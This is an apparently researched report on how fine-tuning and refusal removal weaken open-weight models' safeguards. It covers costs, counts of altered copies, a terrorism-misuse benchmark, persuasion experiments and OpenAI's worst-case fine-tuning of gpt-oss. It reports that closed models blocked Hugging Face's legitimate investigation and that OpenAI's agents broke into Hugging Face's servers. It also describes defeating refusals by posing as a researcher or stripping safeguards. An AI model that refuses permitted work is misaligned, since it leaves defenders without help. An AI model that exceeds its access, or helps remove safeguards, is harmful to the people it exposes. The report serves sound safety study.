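Besides shifting a model's political views, fine-tuning can change how safely it behaves. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety training. In preliminary work, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned early in training on harmless text written by people. Graham and colleagues scored models on how well they pushed back against users' dangerous delusions. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.51 for the model trained on right-leaning applied finance, but rose to 0.82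 for the one trained on right-leaning academic economics. Someone with a training set of answers about pricing and portfolios would have no reason to test how the model responds to delusions.

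## How cheaply refusals are lost, and how far altered models have spread

Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can weaken its refusals, and people also remove them deliberately. By 2026, someone with little expertise could use free software to remove a small open-weight model's refusals in minutes, and thousands of altered copies were available to download.

### Time, money and skill

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions on subjects the original had refused to discuss, according to the newspaper's report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Ten minutes on a rented A100 cost 35 cents at Runpod's price, about as much as fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000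 instruction pairs.

In 2023, researchers cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1 percent for less than $200 on a single GPU, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). Adam Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online.

The bigger change since then is in the skill required. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News, that the work used to need a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. Now, he said, anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. Alice does safety testing for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings.

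Researchers without that interest have reached similar conclusions. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute RAND, tested several open-weight models for biological risks with her team. She called removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost", but said it was within reach of "many capable actors", a smaller group than the one Schwartz described. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (August 2026) reported that its researchers and the non-profit FAR.AI had tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and found that all their built-in safeguards could be defeated.

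Altered copies also appear soon after a release. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Tech Against Terrorism says this takes less than three days for popular models, and it found altered copies of one Alibaba model advertised within a day. The developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times that he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A company that publishes weights therefore can't count on even a week before altered copies circulate.

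Very large models are harder to alter. Hadley says the results at that scale are uncertain and often include some loss of performance, although researchers have shown that refusals can be removed from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Very large models are also harder to run. Hadley gives the example of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which is too large for home hardware. Even in 4 bits, its weights would take up at least 1,400 GB, so it would need five or more of the 288 GB cards, at $54 an hour or more. Most hobbyists could not afford that, but one person who could would be able to offer the altered model to everyone else as an online service.

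### What the counts of altered models include

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. By late September, the site hosted more than 29,000 repositories, or project pages, that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to Tech Against Terrorism research reported by CBS News.

The first figure covers a single method and the second covers any page that makes the claim, so the two do not show a fivefold rise over the summer. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that models altered by the popular method outnumbered those altered in other ways. If so, the total in May was roughly 12,000 at most. The difference between that and 29,000 could come from fast growth, a broader definition or both.

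Both figures can count the same altered model more than once, for example when it is published in versions that store its weights in different numbers of bits, or when other users upload copies. A page may also call a model "uncensored" even though the alteration didn't work. But the counts leave out models on other sites and those that people altered and never published.

Download figures are also a poor measure of use, because one person may download many models, try each once and delete it. The tool developer who spoke to the Financial Times claimed that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with his software and downloaded them 13 million times, which would average about 3,700 downloads per model.

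Actual use is hard to observe because the models run on private computers without an internet connection. NPR found only anecdotes. Several people on X said they had made pornography with altered models, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack. Tech Against Terrorism found one extremist chatbot but no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups used these models.

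The same organisation keeps a record of more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack. Hadley links those cases to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools. But the cases concern AI in general, and NPR notes that people have also used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. The record is evidence that violent people use AI, but it doesn't establish that they depend on altered models.

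### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

The most direct evidence of what altering a model does comes from a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched a pilot at the United Nations on July 1, 2026, and released a larger edition in October. In both, researchers sent models requests that someone planning an attack might make and graded the answers.

| | July pilot | October edition |
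|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | 162 tested, 134 ranked |
| Size of the test | Nearly 2,500 graded answers | 627 requests |
| Altered models | Two, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests | 13, all of which failed |
| Compliance when the user states a harmful purpose | 17% | Just under 2% |
| Compliance when the user claims to be a researcher | 42% | 16.9% |

The October score measures, out of 100, how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on the most serious subjects. A model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that 81 of the 134 ranked models gave a complete answer and another 51 gave some useful advice. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reported that the two models that passed were both from Anthropic.

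The test is strict because a single answer is enough for a model to fail. If a model complied at random with one request in 1,000, and all 627 requests concerned mass-casualty subjects, it would have about a 47 percent chance of failing. The failure of three models in five is therefore a poor guide to how often a typical model complies. But LBC reports that 41 models gave four or more answers that a terrorist could use without further information.

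The strict rule doesn't explain the altered models' results. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after alteration. Both versions came from the same model, so this comparison isolates the effect of the alteration much better than comparing different developers' models would. Before alteration, open-weight and closed models scored similarly. This suggests that a developer's refusal training can work as well in an open-weight model as in a closed one, but only the open-weight model's users can remove it themselves.

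Someone who wants a harmful answer can also pretend to be a researcher, which takes no technical skill. In October this made a usable answer 8.9 times as likely, but the models still gave one in only about a sixth of cases. An altered model complies almost every time, and using it leaves no record that a company could inspect.

The pilot tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse its designers identified, and each request was a single question with no follow-up. Hadley therefore regards its compliance rates as lower bounds for unaltered models, since real users can rephrase a question or keep asking. He directs the benchmark, and his organisation wants governments and developers to fund independent tests of this kind.

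### An answer and the ability to act on it

The October benchmark records whether a model gives the requested answer but, as CBS News reported, doesn't test whether anyone could use it. A confident answer may be wrong, and a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B may lack the knowledge to give a correct one. Alteration can also damage a model, so an altered copy may answer more requests but answer them less well.

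The pilot partly addressed the objection that the same information is already on the internet. For each request, the testers ran automated web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time, then graded the difference between those results and the model's answer. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. In nine cases Hadley judged the content accurate and practical. This is stronger evidence than compliance alone, but the testers assessed only the text of the answers, not what a reader could do with them.

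Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on the long path to a biological attack. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She says the risk is hard to test from beginning to end, so researchers have to rely on partial measurements.

Refusals matter more as open-weight models become more capable. Guerra's team found that the models it tested were comparable to leading ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by NPR, open-weight models lag the best closed models by less than a year. If the lag stays that short, a refusal that prevents little harm today may prevent much more in the next release.

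Altered models may be dangerous even when their answers are technically inaccurate. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he worries more about the encouragement these models give than the information, because they can respond enthusiastically to violent plans. He fears the effect on a person with no other social contact. The published compliance rates don't measure this effect.

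### Mainstream politics and extremist material

Ordinary fine-tuning can shift a model's stance on taxes or immigration without removing its refusals, so someone who wants a model to support a mainstream party gains little from a copy altered to remove them. The counts of altered models on Hugging Face do not measure political fine-tuning.

Extremist material is different because developers train models to decline much of it. LBC reported that in Tech Against Terrorism's October tests, two open-weight models refused questions about how to draw someone into extremism, but versions of both altered to remove refusals answered them.

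But even models with their original safeguards in place don't refuse all requests for extremist material. In September 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models as their developers had released them. The models in ADL's *Safety Divide* included OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3. The ADL combined rates of refusal, evasion of safety rules and harmful content into a score out of 100.

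Phi-4 had the best score, 84, and Gemma 3 the worst, 57, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025). The models produced Holocaust denial in about 14 percent of cases, and none of them refused a prompt based on an antisemitic claim about finance. So refusals only partly blocked hateful argument even before anyone removed them.

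The extreme answers from Graham and colleagues' right-trained economics model suggest that fine-tuning on ordinary political material can weaken that barrier further. Anyone judging a release should therefore test separately for partisan argument, hateful claims and practical help with violence, because a model may argue a partisan case freely and make hateful claims some of the time, yet still refuse to give practical help with violence.

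### The defence of models that refuse less

Refusals also block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead, as CBS News reported. This is a strong example of how refusals can harm defenders, but it doesn't directly show a need for altered copies, because the reports describe the Chinese models only as open-weight.

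Other uses depend more clearly on a model that refuses less. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter says police could use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks. Such users could in principle get special access to a closed model, but they would have to share sensitive material with its developer.

There is also a political argument for removing refusals. The tool developer whom the Financial Times interviewed told NPR that AI resembles a search engine, and that a few large companies now decide which answers are acceptable. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he argues, they will keep their power permanently. His argument is much stronger for refusals that affect lawful speech than for those that prevent instructions for mass murder, but removing refusals wholesale removes both kinds.

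Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, also objects to treating altered models as harmful by definition, because refusals can block helpful uses too. He welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many but called some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations "incompatible with open research". The organisation wants public repositories to prohibit models stripped of their safeguards. Jernite told CBS News that Hugging Face already moderates its site and regularly acts on models that violate its content policy.

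The two sides disagree less about open weights themselves. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, partly because defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. Tech Against Terrorism also opposes a ban on open models and prefers to intervene through testing and distribution. Hadley credits open models with lower costs, better privacy and more independence for countries that will never build a leading model.

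Meta told CBS News that Llama 3.1 undergoes safety evaluations, including simulated attacks, and that its use policy prohibits harmful or illegal uses. The policy gives Meta grounds to object to misuse but is hard to enforce on private computers. Meta declined to comment on the Financial Times' test, but a person close to the company told the newspaper that Meta assesses its models' capabilities before release and doesn't publish a version it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. This assessment is a more relevant safeguard than the use policy because it can remain valid after someone has removed the refusals.

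## What open weights add for someone spreading an ideology

Someone can make a closed model argue for an ideology through instructions alone or through hosted fine-tuning. With open weights, they can also run the altered model without any outsider being able to see what it writes or switch it off. How much that matters depends on how persuasive the model is and how many people it can reach.

### Three routes to a partisan model

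The simplest method is to prompt a model to take one side. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, extracted the central claims of 1,000 news articles and asked three models to write propaganda in support of such claims. They also trained a classifier to recognise propaganda. It labelled 99 percent of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda, 99 percent of Mistral Small 3's and 77 percent of Llama 3.1's. Human experts checked two batches of 100 Llama articles and agreed with the classifier on 90 articles in one batch and 93 in the other. Adding an instruction not to write propaganda did not change GPT-4o's result.

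The classifier responds to features such as loaded language and appeals to fear, so these figures don't measure whether the articles would convince anyone. Prompting also works only if the model complies. OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the request that GPT-4o accepted. Some closed models still comply in 2026. In one of Tech Against Terrorism's October tests, described in Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, xAI's chatbot Grok supplied a complete plan for planting a hostile story about a group and spreading it through anonymous accounts.

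A prompt lasts only while it is part of the conversation, so a chatbot's operator has to send it with every request. This costs very little. Sending a 300-token instruction 1,000 times uses 300,000 tokens, which cost 30 cents at Runpod's lower price of $1 per million. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 pairs costs about the same. The more serious drawback is that a prompt can affect other subjects much less than fine-tuning does, as Graham and colleagues found with right-leaning examples.

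Hosted fine-tuning makes a model's ideological shift last without an instruction in the prompt. In several of the leading experiments, Chen and colleagues, Rozado, Wachter and colleagues, and Graham and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to shift its closed models. Their results on those models don't support keeping weights private, because the weights were already private.

A company that hosts a fine-tuned model can monitor its use and shut it down. It can also stop selling fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing with its self-serve service. If other hosts do the same, open weights will add more to what a propagandist can do, even if the open-weight models don't change.

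With open weights, someone spreading an ideology can train and use a model without anyone else seeing the training data or the requests. The only outsiders who can interfere are those who distribute copies. The National reported that Tech Against Terrorism wants companies that host, list or sell models to verify the identity of anyone who gets access, and to keep altered copies that fail an independent test out of search results and app stores. These measures don't affect a model that its owner never publishes.

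| | Prompting a closed model | Hosted fine-tuning | Fine-tuning open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 pairs | None needed | $37.50 at GPT-4o's price | About 30 cents for 8 billion parameters |
| Strength of effect | Strong on the subject named, uneven on others | Strong, including on untrained subjects | Strong on the trained subject, sometimes weaker on others |
| Persistence | While the instruction is present | Until the host withdraws the model | Permanent |
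| Who can see the use | The developer | The developer, who also sees the training data | Only the person running it |
| Who can stop it | The developer | The developer | Sites and sellers that distribute copies |

The table omits a fourth option, prompting an open-weight model on a private computer. This gives the same privacy without any training. Compared with this, fine-tuning only makes the stance more consistent and saves the user from repeating the instruction.

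### How well models persuade

A model that argues for one party every time may still convince nobody, so measuring persuasion requires testing people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such test, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

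Chatting with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word text by the same model. The best prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, was 27 percent more effective than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in pre-training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, so the developer's post-training choices mattered more than a tenfold increase in scale.

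Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways to make open-weight Llama models more persuasive. First, they fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their earlier tests. This added only 0.26 points, a difference that could be due to chance. For the second method, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the reply that the reward model scored highest.

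The reward model added 2.3 points on average. It raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could train and run highly persuasive models and avoid a closed developer's safeguards.

However, the small model relied on an expensive system. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. At the study's average of 9 minutes each, 56,283 conversations take more than 8,400 hours, which would cost about $169,000 if participants earned $20 an hour. The result shows that a small open-weight model can persuade well with such a system, but not that a 30-cent run on a few hundred examples has the same effect.

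In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got a different result from ordinary fine-tuning. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that someone else had altered to refuse less and trained it first on text from conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments. They showed 835 Americans texts on ten political questions, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state. Each participant read either neutral texts or arguments that one of four models had tailored to their profile.

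Training on persuasive arguments raised the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. A further round of preference training added almost nothing.

The comparison is with the conspiracy-trained model, not the original Llama, so if the conspiracy text had made the model a worse writer, the second stage may have partly repaired the damage. The reported averages imply a larger effect, about 0.57 standard deviations, relative to the neutral texts, which changed attitudes by 0.06. But the neutral texts were not personalised, so that difference doesn't isolate the effect of the training either.

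GPT-4's arguments did no better than the neutral texts, which is surprising because a single message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points out of 100 in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not register their plan in advance, and they measured attitudes only immediately after reading. Their finding is a reason to test persuasive fine-tuning again, but it is not enough to overturn the null result from the much larger study.

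In both experiments, the researchers trained models to argue well for any position. They didn't test the kind of fine-tuning that shifts a model's ideology, so we still don't know whether a model trained to favour one party also argues for it more convincingly.

### Models against expert persuaders

The strongest models persuade better than skilled people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI model or a human. A control group had a non-political chat with ChatGPT. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinions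 compared with the control.

| Persuader | Average effect in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their small improvement could be due to chance.

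Speed and length seem to explain the models' advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to how much they thought the other side had made up. Hackenburg and colleagues had found in their 2025 experiments that about 30 percent of the claims from the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would be inaccurate. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many claims.

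Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again, a median of ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

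The best evidence that AI can outdo expert persuaders comes from experiments on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the researchers steered with prompts rather than ideological fine-tuning. Large open-weight models might do as well, but these experiments did not include any.

### Reaching an audience

The participants in these experiments had signed up for a study and knew they would have a conversation. A political group has to find people willing to talk to the AI, and paying for their time costs far more than running the model. In a typical conversation the AI wrote about 2,500 tokens. Including the earlier text it processes again at each turn, the total is around 12,000 tokens, which costs 12 cents at Runpod's higher price of $10 per million. Paying someone $12 an hour for a conversation of median length, 14 minutes, would cost $2.80.

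Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the number of people who see a piece of online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more than quality. Messaging services and social networks also require accounts and identity checks, which limit how many people an automated persuader can contact. The researchers think labels offer less protection, since earlier research found that marking a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

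A group that can't attract people to its own chatbot can post model-written replies where they already argue online. Pazzaglia and colleagues studied this in 2025 with a Llama 2 model trained on comments and replies from 16 Reddit communities, including partisan and conspiracy forums. They took ten comments and collected replies to them from four versions of the model and from real users. Sixteen people rated each reply from 1 to 5 for credibility, meaning how human it seemed.

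The fine-tuned model scored 3.87 when its prompt included the forum and the title of the discussion, compared with 3.71 for the real users. Pazzaglia and colleagues say the model surpassed human replies, but the gap of 0.16 is probably too small to support this, because it could easily be due to chance. Sixteen raters and ten comments give 160 ratings for each kind of reply. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.11, even if every rating is independent.

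The experiment suggests that a cheaply trained model can pass as a Reddit user in a single reply. Raters judged only how human and how provocative the replies were, so the experiment doesn't show whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Fine-tuning wasn't needed to make replies provocative, since the original model with a prompt got the highest provocativeness score, 4.03.

Posing as a human also makes a bot less persuasive. A bot that answers within a second in 300 words is obviously not human, and one that slows down and writes less loses the advantage that AI models had over expert persuaders. Even so, the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as coached elite debaters, whom few political groups could afford to employ.

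### Observed use

People have been building extremist chatbots for several years. The best-known early case is GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber made in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open-weight model, on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse. He then had bots post thousands of the model's messages on the same board. Hugging Face later blocked downloads of the model. The case showed that one person could train and deploy such a model, but not that the model could win converts, because users of the board already posted similar material.

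GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremism and technology, described customised chatbots that 4chan users had made to produce violent sexual stories, some involving neo-Nazis. It warned that such chatbots could make it easier for extremists to justify real violence, but did not measure this effect.

Other extremist chatbots needed no training. Tech Against Terrorism's 2024 *News Mention* describes racist chatbots whose makers had instructed them to deny the Holocaust. Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, called them "rudimentary" but said they could be used for radicalisation and propaganda.

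The most recent case became public in October 2026. LBC reports that a man who calls himself a National Socialist took an open-weight model without safeguards, gave it a persona and sold access for less than $15. The model answered questions about making explosives and toxins and wrote a tribute to a terrorist. Enter.co, citing a WIRED report, says instead that he used the altered model to train his own chatbot.

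The persona may have been only a prompt. If so, the case shows what people can do with a model whose refusals have been removed, and is not an example of ideological fine-tuning. Either way, the seller depended on open weights, because the developer of a closed model could have shut down his account. He charged for access, but that doesn't show that many people paid.

Tech Against Terrorism found no terrorist or extremist use of the models, CBS News reported, with this chatbot as the one exception. The finding is weak reassurance because private use is so hard to observe, but claims of widespread use also lack support.

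Political parties and governments have larger budgets and existing audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that election campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for text conversations with voters and other members of the public. Those reports are evidence that AI is being used to persuade people, but not that a party or state has fine-tuned a model to share its ideology. A campaign that can prompt a closed model to argue its case has little reason to train its own, unless the developer refuses the work or the campaign wants to hide it.

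### Legitimate uses

Many people have honest reasons to change a model's politics. Since most unaltered chat models score left of centre, a conservative newspaper might reasonably want to correct that lean and have an assistant that shares its outlook. A university might prefer a model that explains several positions, like Rozado's DepolarizingGPT. Both would use the same procedure as a propagandist, so a host that screens for political content would block them too.

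A campaign could also simulate public opinion, for example by trying out the wording of a leaflet on simulated voters before paying for a poll. Unaltered chat models work poorly for this when they avoid taking sides. Fine-tuning removes that obstacle but doesn't make the simulation accurate, as Paschalides and colleagues' test on congressional bills showed. The campaign would need to check simulated answers against a sample of real ones before relying on them.

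Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to write propaganda when asked. Jose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to prefer factual articles to propagandistic ones on the same subject. When the prompt asked for propaganda, the share of articles that the classifier labelled as propaganda fell from 77 percent to 10 percent with the best method. Two experts read 50 of the new articles, and one judged 49 of them free of propaganda while the other judged all 50 free of it. The researchers needed a model that would write propaganda on request, because they used Llama's own propaganda as training examples of what to avoid. Their safeguard would suit a company that runs its own chatbot better than a developer who publishes weights.

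Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap access to persuasive AI might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Open weights would let the smaller groups keep their strategy private and continue working if a host changed its rules.

Researchers also benefit from that independence. When OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning ends, outsiders will lose that way of repeating Graham and colleagues' training of GPT-4.1, but anyone can still repeat their work on the open-weight Gemma. Without open-weight models, independent study of ideological shifts would depend on what developers choose to offer.

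### The dispute over added harm

One view is that cheap fine-tuning adds little because persuasive text was never scarce. Propagandists lack audiences and trust, and changing a model's political stance supplies neither. The persuasion experiments mostly support this view. Prompts were enough to make closed models more persuasive than experts, and most of the effect disappeared within months, even among people who had a whole conversation with a model. In the 2025 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues also doubted that people would sustain demanding political discussions with a model outside a survey. Fine-tuning an open-weight model doesn't make the effect last longer or make people more willing to have those discussions.

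The opposing view is that a recruiter doesn't need to reach millions if a chatbot can spend months encouraging one isolated teenager. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has warned that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", as GNET reported, and he compared this with the popularity of sexual chatbots. Hadley has a similar fear. The developer of a closed service might at least notice such conversations and stop them.

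The experiments provide little evidence about this danger because they measured the effect of one conversation, or a few texts, on adults who had volunteered for a survey. A companion chatbot that someone talks to every day could have a more lasting effect, because each conversation could renew an influence that would otherwise fade. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. But repetition might also bore people or put them off, and no experiment described here tested repeated conversations with a partisan model.

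Leaving persuasive AI to a few companies is also risky. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a campaign rely on the same closed models, the developers could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models can be used to promote. Open weights weaken that power because a group whose views a developer rejects can still use its own model. Publishing the weights therefore helps dissident movements in authoritarian states as well as neo-Nazi networks.

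The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate mainstream from extremist politics. Closed models already write good arguments about taxes or immigration, so open weights add little there beyond secrecy. They add more for extremist material, which developers of closed models refuse to produce and try to detect, because prompting and hosted fine-tuning don't reliably produce it. The extremist chatbot sold in 2026 is a real example, but one product with an unknown number of users can't show how large the added harm is.

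## What developers can do before release: worst-case tests, data filtering and tamper resistance

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous further training would make the model, filter hazardous text out of the pre-training data, and try to build safeguards that survive later training. These measures work best against dangerous capabilities. The researchers who developed them did not test whether they prevent an ideological shift, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Because filtering has to happen before pre-training, a developer who finds a serious problem in a finished model may have to train a new one or keep the weights private.

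### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Developers have usually estimated the risk of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will alter. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could through worst-case fine-tuning, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

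They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars for GPU time, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That budget would pay for more than three million of the 30-cent runs on an 8-billion-parameter model.

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. It then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's skills in biology and cybersecurity, giving it practice tasks from each field and tools such as a web browser. OpenAI did not release the altered weights.

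The team compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss scored no better than o3, it was probably below that level too.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

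Refusals are a poor measure of an open-weight model's risk. On one biology test, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human experts' baseline. A developer who tested only the original would have missed this capability.

Cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. On simulated networks that required several steps, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too early, which specialist training did not fix.

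Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open-weight models but would not substantially advance it. They say this finding contributed to the decision to release the models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

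The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. But it may understate the absolute risk, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try restoring the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio provided a partial outside check.

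Wallace and colleagues recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds beyond existing models, because small additions can accumulate over a series of releases.

### Persuasion and ideology are outside the test

The gpt-oss study did not cover persuasion or ideology. It followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for identifying capabilities that could cause severe harm. In the early beta version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

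OpenAI now addresses persuasion through other policies. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave; limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations into misuse. These policies depend on control that OpenAI gives up when it publishes a model's weights.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a LessWrong commentary, objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework. The policy may change again, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version.

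Worst-case testing was uncommon even for the more familiar risks when OpenAI did its study. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month earlier, found no evidence in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models comprehensively tested what their models could do without safeguards. Some may have done so privately.

A worst-case test for political stance would be cheap, but the direction of its result is easy to predict because every model in the earlier fine-tuning experiments shifted to some degree. Developers would learn more by measuring how often the altered model gives extreme answers and whether it persuades people better than a closed model with a suitable prompt. The closed model would serve as the baseline, as o3 did in the biology tests. A thousand nine-minute conversations would cost about $3,000 if participants earned $20 an hour, a small sum for a company that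 considers attackers with million-dollar budgets.

### How data filtering works

Data filtering tries to prevent the danger that worst-case fine-tuning only measures. The most extensive public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying how strictly they filtered the data.

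Their filter has two stages. First, software checks each document against a list of technical terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks, so they go straight into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classifies each remaining document as hazardous or ordinary science.

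This two-stage design used only an estimated 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model, because the slower check covered only a small part of the data. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 cards, which would cost about $12,600 at Runpod's price.

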